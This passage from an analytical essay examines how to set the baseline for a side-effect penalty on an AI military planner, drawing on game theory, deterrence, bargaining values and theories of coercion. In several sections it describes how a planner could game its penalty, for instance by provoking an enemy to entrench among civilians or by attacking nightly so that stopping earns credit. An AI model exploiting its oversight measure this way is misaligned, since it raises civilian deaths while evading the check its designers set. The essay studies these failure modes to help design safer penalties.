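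(25 + 15*v*) − (10 + 50*v*) = 15 − 35*v*

If the planner is charged in full for harm the enemy does in reply, Strike saves 2,000 lives. With half the charge, Strike saves the equivalent of 250, and with no charge it adds 1,500 deaths. Applying the discount consistently makes striking harder to justify, because it reduces the credit for preventing raids by more than it reduces the charge for the enemy's digging in.

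All these sums treat killing someone as no worse than failing to save someone, which McMahan rejects. In one of his examples, an attack would save 20 civilians but kill 10 others as a side effect, and he considers it disproportionate. Suppose the 1,000 people who die on a quiet front would die under any policy. Compared with Hold, Strike then prevents 5,000 deaths and leads to 3,000 others. If we attribute all 3,000 to the planner, the ratio of deaths prevented to deaths caused is below the two to one that McMahan finds too low. A military authority that shared his view could reject Strike even though it reduces the total number of deaths.

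### Would a discount reward provocation?

With a baseline of 10, Strike scores −5 if the enemy waits. If the enemy digs in among civilians, the score is

20 − (15 + 15*v*) = 5 − 15*v*

This is higher than −5 whenever *v* is less than 2/3, so with half charge the planner scores higher if the enemy digs in, even though 1,500 more people die. The planner could cause this by shelling the enemy's positions in open country and leaving the road into the city clear.

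Hurka's compromise wouldn't remove this incentive, because digging in affects only how much harm the strike does. But it would charge the planner in full for raids the planner provoked, including any it provoked to raise the baseline.

There are moral grounds for withdrawing the discount when the planner provokes the enemy deliberately. Bazargan's definition of enabled harm covers only what the enemy does against our will. McMahan argues that harm is much harder to justify as a means than as a side effect. In his example, killing five innocent people might be proportionate as a side effect of saving 100, but not as a means of saving them, and perhaps not even as a means of saving 300.

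States and rebels may have the same incentive as the planner. *International Rescue and Mediated Consequences* reports Alan Kuperman's claim that Bosnian Muslim leaders declared independence in 1992 knowing it would provoke violent retaliation and hoping the retaliation would bring in foreign forces. The article also cites Alex Bellamy and Paul Williams, who found no evidence that the prospect of humanitarian intervention causes violence that wouldn't have happened anyway.

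A designer would find it hard to withdraw the discount only for deliberate provocation. A program that searches for the highest-scoring plan may pick one that drives the enemy into the city, even if nothing in the program clearly amounts to an intention to do so. Charging the planner in full for the enemy's harm removes the reward for such a plan, and no one has to identify an intention. The case for full charge is therefore stronger in a side-effect penalty than in a moral judgement of a general.

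Charging the planner in full for harm the enemy does in reply still leaves it open to blackmail. Suppose the enemy threatens to burn the city if the planner strikes. With a baseline of 10 points, the penalty for striking would be 190 points. Only a very steep discount on the deaths due to the enemy's choice would help, because they make up 17,500 of the 20,000 deaths. If the strike is worth 20 points, the planner would carry it out only if *v*, the weight on those deaths, were below 1/35.

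It would be more useful to ask whether the enemy would carry out its threat. Burning the city is the worst option for the enemy, so a best-response model treats the threat as a bluff. If there is good evidence that the threat is real, the designer can count any later deaths that giving in would invite. But 20,000 people would still die if the planner struck, and it's hard to see why a penalty for civilian deaths should ignore most of them.

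## Is there any reference state that does not depend on the planner's own policy?

A planner can exploit a baseline more easily if the baseline moves with its own conduct. Designers would therefore like a reference that stays the same whatever the planner does or would have done. A short argument suggests that they can't have one:

1. The baseline has to include the enemy's conduct, because the enemy causes or influences much of the harm.
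2. The enemy's conduct depends on which policy it expects the planner to follow.
3. Doing nothing is also a policy, so an inactive planner still gives the enemy something to expect.
4. The baseline therefore depends on some policy of the planner's.

Most people would agree that the baseline should include the enemy's conduct. Without it, the designer could count only deaths from accidents, disease and the planner's own weapons, and even the number killed by those weapons depends on where the enemy takes cover.

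Whether the enemy acts on its expectations is a question of fact. If a designer knew that the enemy was an avenger, which burns the city whatever it expects, the baseline wouldn't depend on the planner at all. But the research on hijackers and insurgents suggests that real enemies often react, though the size and direction of the reaction vary.

### Doing nothing is also a policy

Inaction can itself be a policy, even though "the planner does nothing" sounds like the absence of one. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) describes a theory of deterrence as a theory of how to use military force skilfully by not using it. A deterrent threat works through what the enemy expects to happen if it makes a certain move. If the threat succeeds, the planner never has to carry it out, and an observer sees an army that stays where it is.

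In the invented war, the planner appears to do nothing under both Hold and Deter while the enemy waits, but the baseline is 6,000 deaths under Hold and 1,000 under Deter. A designer who asks what would have happened if the planner had done nothing therefore has to specify how it would have responded to a raid.

The designer could instead imagine that nobody ever built the planner, but then human commanders would run the army, and the enemy would have expectations about them too. It would wait if they were known for retaliating and raid if they were known for timidity. The designer could also remove the army, but what the enemy would do to an undefended city has little to do with any choice the planner faced.

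### What the enemy makes of a surprise

Even a complete description of the planner's policy may not determine the baseline. Suppose the planner has struck every night for months, and the designer imagines that it stops striking from tonight. The enemy expected a strike and has to interpret the absence of one.

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker points out in *Knowledge, Belief and Counterfactual Reasoning in Games* (reprinted 2016) that people deciding what to do have to consider situations they know will never arise. An enemy that waits under Deter does so because of what would follow a raid it never launches. In *Belief revision in games* (1998), Stalnaker adds that whether a choice is rational depends on the player's beliefs and on how the player would revise them after a surprise.

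The next table shows three conclusions that the enemy might draw from the quiet night. The planner behaves identically in all of them.

| What the enemy concludes | What it does | Deaths, in hundreds |
|---|---|---|
| The strikes will resume tomorrow | Stays entrenched | 15 |
| The planner has given up fighting | Raids | 60 |
| The planner will strike back if attacked | Waits | 10 |

Each response is the best one available to the enemy, given what the enemy has concluded. The designer could assume that the enemy knows the planner's new policy, which selects the raid, but this is an extra assumption about the enemy's beliefs.

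Stalnaker also quotes the economists Fudenberg and Tirole on why this problem is peculiar to games. In an ordinary decision problem, they say, events with no chance of happening are set outside the model and make no difference. In a game, what would happen if a player acted differently matters, and the game itself determines it. Stalnaker doubts that the difference lies in the subject matter, and attributes it to how people happened to formulate the two theories. If he is right, models of household robots could always have included people's reactions to surprise.

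### Which policy does the baseline depend on?

The argument shows that the baseline depends on some policy of the planner's side, real or imagined, but not that it depends on the policy the designer is judging.

Suppose the designer specifies a baseline in which the planner holds no matter what and the enemy knows it. In that baseline, the enemy raids and 6,000 people die. This figure stays the same whether the planner actually holds, strikes or deters, though the designer could have got a different one by choosing a different reference policy.

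To reach the stronger conclusion, we need a further premise, namely that the policy being judged has already shaped what the enemy expects in the baseline. This can happen through reputation. Suppose that in the baseline the planner's government announces that it will hold, and the enemy doesn't know whether to believe it. Let π be the probability the enemy assigns to a secret order to strike back. A raid is worth 5 to the enemy if there is no such order and −1 if there is, so on average it is worth

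5(1 − π) − π = 5 − 6π

Waiting is worth 3 in either case. The enemy therefore raids if π is below 1/3 and waits if π is above it.

If the planner has retaliated against every raid for years, the enemy will probably doubt the announcement. With π at 1/2, the enemy waits, and the baseline is 1,000 deaths. If the planner has always let raids pass, π is close to zero, the enemy raids, and the baseline is 6,000 deaths. The reference policy is Hold in both cases, so the 5,000-death difference comes entirely from the planner's record.

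A penalty based on this baseline would perversely fall on the planner with a record of firmness if it strikes, because its baseline is low and Strike exceeds it by 3,000 deaths. The planner with a record of weakness gets the high baseline and can strike without any penalty.

A planner in its first war has no record, but the enemy may judge it by the generals it replaced or by other armies. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* similarly argues that a man with a good imitation handgun can rob people partly because others have used real guns. If the enemy's expectations come from armies with other policies, the baseline still doesn't depend on the policy being judged. But if those armies all use the same AI planner, the enemy learns about its policy by watching them, and the stronger conclusion applies even before the planner's first move in this war.

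The designer can make the baseline independent of the planner's record by stipulating that the enemy believes the announcement. This is somewhat less realistic, since an enemy that had suffered years of retaliation would be unlikely to believe it immediately.

### Peace, the worst case and the value of the game

The argument also assumes that a reference has to represent what would otherwise have happened. A designer who drops this requirement can find references that do not depend on any policy.

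The obvious candidate is the state of the world before the war. If violence killed 100 people in the last year of peace, nothing the planner does now will change that number, and investigators can check it. But it doesn't show what would have happened once the enemy was ready to attack. An authority that rejected every plan with more deaths than the last year of peace would reject Hold, Strike and Deter, although Deter leads to far fewer deaths than the other two. The designer also has to choose a date, which matters if violence was already rising. And if the planner was in service before the war, its conduct may have affected how peaceful that year was.

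The designer could also use the best guarantee the planner can give as the reference state. To find it, the designer works out the most deaths that any enemy could cause under each policy, then takes the lowest figure. This requires no assumption about the enemy's aims or expectations. In the invented war, however, the guarantee is only that no more than 20,000 people will die, which is the worst-case baseline under which all three policies are excused.

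If we remove Scorch from the enemy's options, the most deaths possible are 6,000 under Hold and 7,000 under both Strike and Deter. The guarantee is then 6,000, which the planner secures by holding. Deter looks bad because an enemy that wants as many deaths as possible will raid anyway, and striking back adds to the toll. A designer who uses this reference therefore has to ignore deterrence. The guarantee also depends heavily on which options the enemy is assumed to have, since removing Scorch lowers it from 20,000 to 6,000.

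Game theory provides a reference for zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is always the other side's loss. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every such game between two players with a finite number of options has a single value. If both sides may choose at random, one can guarantee itself at least this value on average, and the other can prevent it from averaging more. A game may have several equilibria, but they all give the same value, so the designer doesn't have to choose between them.

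Civilian harm is seldom exactly what the two sides are fighting over. If it were, the enemy would want as many deaths as possible, and the value of the invented war would again be 20,000. Suppose instead that the planner cares only about keeping the enemy's payoff low. The enemy can guarantee itself 2 by entrenching, and the planner can hold it to 2 by striking, so the value is 2 and 4,000 people die. But the planner can also hold the enemy to 2 by tossing a coin to choose between Strike and Deter. This is also part of an equilibrium, in which the enemy still entrenches but an average of 2,750 people die. The theorem therefore fixes the enemy's payoff but not the number of civilian deaths.

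A zero-sum game also rules out deterrence, which Schelling argues requires common interest as well as conflict. In the invented war, the planner and the enemy could both benefit from a quiet front. A planner that wanted only to hurt the enemy would prefer Strike to Deter because Strike leaves the enemy with 2 instead of 3, even though 3,000 more civilians die under Strike.

### Bargaining from threats

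Can a game with some common interest have a single value too? Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his earlier bargaining theory to situations involving threats. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, quote John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's distinction between fixed and variable threats. With fixed threats, the situation determines what each side gets if they don't agree, while with variable threats, each side chooses and commits to what it will do in that case.

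Another invented game illustrates how variable threats work. The planner and the enemy can each show restraint or devastate the other's territory. Each cell gives the planner's payoff, then the enemy's.

| | Enemy restrains | Enemy devastates |
|---|---|---|
| **Planner restrains** | 4, 4 | −4, 1 |
| **Planner devastates** | 2, −2 | −5, −6 |

If there is nothing to negotiate, both sides restrain themselves. Each does better with restraint whatever the other does, and they get 4 each.

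When the sides can negotiate and pay each other, each first commits to what it will do if the talks fail. They then agree on mutual restraint, which has the highest combined payoff, 8, and split equally whatever they gain compared with failed talks.

| What the sides threaten | Payoffs if talks fail | Payoffs after agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both threaten only restraint | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |
| Only the planner threatens devastation | 2, −2 | 6, 2 |
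| Only the enemy threatens devastation | −4, 1 | 1.5, 6.5 |
| Both threaten devastation | −5, −6 | 4.5, 3.5 |

Each side now does better by threatening devastation, whatever the other threatens, so they end up in the last row, where mutual devastation would lose them a combined 11 points. Avoiding it gains them 19 points, or 9.5 each, leaving the planner with 4.5 and the enemy with 3.5. The enemy gives half a point to a planner that would have shown restraint anyway.

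Kalai and Kalai show how to get this result from a single formula. If A is the planner's payoff and B the enemy's, then

planner's value = max (A + B)/2 + minimax (A − B)/2

The first term is the most each side could get if they shared everything equally, which is 4. The second is the value of a zero-sum game in which each side tries to maximize its lead over the other. Both sides devastate in that game, which gives the planner (−5 + 6)/2 = 0.5. The enemy's value is 4 − 0.5 = 3.5. *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (2011) points out that every two-player game splits into a cooperative and a competitive part in exactly one way. Kalai and Kalai call the sum of the two terms the cooperative-competitive value, or coco value.

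They prove that no other value meets six conditions they consider reasonable. For example, the two sides must achieve the highest possible total payoff, and losing an option must never make a player better off. They also show that when the sides can pay each other and know each other's payoffs, the main theories of bargaining with variable threats all give this value.

This value seems to be what the designer was looking for, because it follows from the payoffs alone and the planner can't change it by choosing a different policy. But Kalai and Kalai say they aren't trying to describe how people behave. They address much of their discussion to an arbitrator who wants an efficient and fair settlement, and a fair settlement can be very different from what would otherwise have happened.

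One of their examples shows when the two are close. Two hot-dog sellers each choose between an airport, where demand is 40 hot dogs a day, and a beach, where it is 100. The first seller earns $1 on each sale and the second earns $2. They earn most in total if the first goes to the airport and the second to the beach. In the settlement, the second pays the first $55 a day, because she could otherwise come to the beach and take half his customers. The beach is the better place for each of them whatever the other does, so her threat is a realistic account of what would happen if the talks failed. The threats in the devastation game aren't realistic, because both sides would prefer restraint when the time came to carry them out.

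A threat is hard to believe if its maker doesn't want to carry it out, so Nash's theory assumes that the sides can bind themselves to their threats. Schelling gives the example of a driver who claims the right of way by giving up the power to stop, but a state may find it difficult to give up the power to spare its enemy. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem if the players meet repeatedly and can sign contracts. Enemies meet repeatedly, but they have no court to enforce a contract.

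The coco value is also a pair of payoffs, whereas a side-effect penalty requires a number of deaths. The designer could count the deaths under mutual restraint, but that would be a demanding standard based on an agreement nobody has signed. If the designer instead counted the deaths in the devastation both sides threatened, almost any plan would pass.

### Paying for worse weapons

The coco value doesn't depend on the planner's policy, but it does depend on its weapons. Suppose the planner acquires a bomb that makes devastation 10 points worse for the enemy and no better for the planner. The planner's value rises from 4.5 to 9.5, and the enemy's falls from 3.5 to −1.5. Both sides still show restraint, so the bomb changes only the size of the payment.

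The pseudonymous writer Diffractor, in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, considers this a serious flaw. If one side gains the power to do something it doesn't care about, but which the other side would pay $1,000 to avoid, it can demand $500 for not doing it. Both sides then have a reason to invent worse and worse ways to hurt each other, even if they never use them.

*Cooperative Strategic Games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2017) extends the value to games with many players. One of its conditions is that everyone gets the same amount if no group of players has an effective threat. Unequal shares therefore reflect unequal power to hurt, which seems a strange basis for deciding how many civilian deaths to excuse.

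Diffractor traces the problem to the condition that having more options never makes a player worse off. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. If a car happens to have no steering wheel, through no fault of its driver, a sensible opponent will swerve. Fitting a wheel gives the driver an extra option but can leave him worse off, because the opponent can now demand that he swerve some of the time. Similarly, people might pay to avoid harm from someone who couldn't do otherwise, yet refuse to pay someone who chose to threaten them.

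As a remedy, Diffractor suggests that the sides fall back on an equilibrium if talks fail, so that neither side's fallback is a move it would regret. Diffractor uses correlated equilibria, in which the players may coordinate through a shared random signal and neither gains by ignoring it. In the devastation game, the only correlated equilibrium is mutual restraint, so the bomb has no effect and each side gets 4. Many games have several such equilibria, though, and Diffractor admits there is no principled way to choose among them that he knows of. A designer who used an equilibrium as the baseline for a side-effect penalty would also face the circularity problem.

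One reply to the post defends the coco value by arguing that players who can choose a policy in advance may sensibly commit to a threat, just as a driver in Chicken may sensibly commit to going straight. The reply adds that using an equilibrium as the fallback gives players a reason to change their own preferences before the talks to get a better equilibrium.

### The ROSE value

The ROSE (random-order surplus extraction) value, a later proposal, is meant to give a single answer that depends less on threats. One side, picked at random, moves first, and the other will choose whatever response suits it best. The first mover chooses an action and pays the other just enough to choose the response with the highest combined payoff. The second mover then proposes the best outcome available to both, lets the first mover keep what it has already secured, and takes the rest. The ROSE value is the average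 over the two orders.

If the planner moves first in the devastation game, it restrains itself. The enemy would get 4 by doing the same, so the planner can claim the remaining 4 of the total of 8. If the planner devastated instead, the enemy's best response would be restraint. The enemy would then get −2 out of a total of 0, so the planner could claim only 2. The result is the same if the enemy moves first, so each side's ROSE value is 4 and neither side pays the other.

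With the bomb added, the enemy's best response to devastation is worth −12 and the total is −10, so the planner could still claim only 2. The bomb hurts the enemy under every response, so it reduces the total by as much as it reduces what the planner has to leave the enemy.

A conditional threat can still raise the planner's ROSE value. Suppose the enemy can also withdraw, which gives the planner 6 and the enemy 1 if the planner shows restraint. Devastating an enemy that withdraws gives the same payoffs as devastating one that shows restraint. Both ROSE values are still 4. Now suppose the planner can also issue an ultimatum that it will devastate the enemy's territory unless the enemy withdraws. The enemy's best response is to withdraw for a payoff of 1, so the planner can claim 6 of the total 7 when it moves first. It still gets 4 when it moves second. Its ROSE value rises to 5, and the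 enemy's falls to 3.

A more terrible bomb wouldn't increase this gain, because the enemy can always withdraw and get 1. The planner's profit from a conditional threat depends on what it can obtain by the threat, whereas under the coco value it would depend on how much the threat hurts. This is an improvement on the coco value, but threats still affect the reference.

It isn't clear that a designer should exclude all conditional threats. Deter is itself a conditional threat, and it saves 5,000 lives compared with Hold. A householder who will resist burglars is also making a conditional threat, and nobody thinks he should hand over his gold instead. A bargaining rule that ignored such resistance would favour whoever attacked first. The mathematics doesn't distinguish a standing order to defend a city from an ultimatum to abandon one, so someone has to decide which is legitimate.

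The ROSE value has other weaknesses. Nobody seems to have shown that it is the only value that satisfies a convincing set of conditions when both sides have several options. If the sides can't pay each other, there may be more than one ROSE outcome. The ROSE value can also give very little to someone who does others a favour. For example, a baker who has already baked a loaf, and can only sell it or throw it away, gets about a penny for it however hungry the customer is. Likewise, an enemy that could spare a city without losing anything would get almost nothing for doing so.

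The ROSE value has the same limitation as the coco value when used as a reference for deaths. It specifies how to divide the gains from an agreement, but an enemy that has made no agreement may still raid.

### Threats and offers

Philosophers who study coercion also need a baseline, to tell threats from offers. A robber who demands a wallet at gunpoint makes his victim worse off than before, while a bookseller who demands an exorbitant price for a first edition doesn't, although in a sense he also threatens to withhold something. According to *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, most philosophical work on coercion since Robert Nozick's 1969 essay has compared the victim's situation with some baseline. Some theories set the baseline by what the person wanted or expected, or by what would have happened in the normal course of events, and others by what the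 person has a right to.

Whether the planner's standing order to strike back counts as a threat or an offer depends on this choice. Under Deter, the enemy waits and gets a payoff of 3.

| Baseline for the enemy | Enemy's payoff in the baseline | Effect of Deter |
|---|---|---|
| The planner normally holds, and the enemy raids | 5 | Worse off by 2, so a threat |
| The planner normally strikes, and the enemy entrenches | 2 | Better off by 1, so an offer |
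| The planner holds, and the enemy has no right to raid | 3 | No change |

The normal course of events depends on the planner's own past behavior. A planner can make its demands look like an offer by attacking every night for a month and then proposing to stop if the enemy meets them. In a side-effect penalty, the same trick would make the harm of the attacks part of the baseline, so the planner would get credit for ending them. This is the stronger form of dependence, in which the planner's policy shapes the reference a designer later uses to judge it.

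A baseline of rights does not depend on the planner's policy, because the planner doesn't acquire a right to attack people by doing it often. But somebody has to decide what each side has a right to, and the enemy will disagree. This baseline also brings back the moral qualifications that philosophers of war argue about. And how an enemy should behave is a poor guide to what this enemy would have done.

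A designer could instead remove the planner's side and ask what the enemy would have gained if nobody had opposed it. The planner can't influence this reference. However, the enemy might have taken the city and gained more than 5, so any defence would count as making the enemy worse off. If the designer removes only the AI system, the human commanders remain, and they have a policy of their own.

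*Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* argues for paying less attention to the victim's baseline and more to what weapons the coercer has, how much damage he can do, and whether he is likely to carry out his threat. A child with a water pistol may sincerely intend a threat and still coerce nobody. A designer could similarly limit how much power the planner may acquire over other people, without estimating what those people would otherwise have done. The limit might have stopped the planner from acquiring the bomb in the devastation game. But an authority couldn't use it to judge whether a strike with weapons the planner already has saves more people than it kills.

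### A reference agreed in advance

A designer can also have the government or a military authority fix the reference state before the planner's first move. The authority writes down a reference policy, what the enemy would know about it, and which enemy model applies. For example, it might specify that the planner holds, that the enemy is certain of this, and that the mixture of enemy types used earlier gives the probabilities. The baseline is then 5,450 deaths. This baseline still depends on a policy, but one that the authority chose and the planner can't alter.

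Writing down the reference policy makes people openly defend choosing Hold over Deter, but the choice still matters just as much. If the reference policy were Deter, the raider and the garrison would both wait. The baseline would then be 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 200 = 19.5, or 1,950 deaths, and Strike's 4,000 deaths would count as a large excess instead of a saving.

The authority could agree on a fixed number of deaths, such as 3,000, instead of modeling the enemy. Strike exceeds this by 1,000, Hold exceeds it by 3,000, and Deter stays below it. A fixed number is simple and hard to manipulate, but it is a limit on harm, not an estimate of what would otherwise have happened. If the enemy would have waited anyway, the planner can add 2,000 deaths without penalty. If the enemy is an avenger, the planner is penalized for 17,000 deaths it could not prevent.

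The two sides in a war could in principle agree on the reference, but the threats would come back, because each side would want to know what happens if they fail to agree. In the devastation game, a side that had just acquired the bomb could demand a reference that favoured it.

Another reply to Diffractor's post proposes that the fallback should reflect what actually happens when bargaining breaks down. But when people reach an agreement, nobody finds out how the conflict they avoided would have gone, so the reply suggests using the results of negotiations that failed. A designer who did this would rely on wars that nobody managed to prevent, and the enemies in those wars may have been unusually hard to deter.
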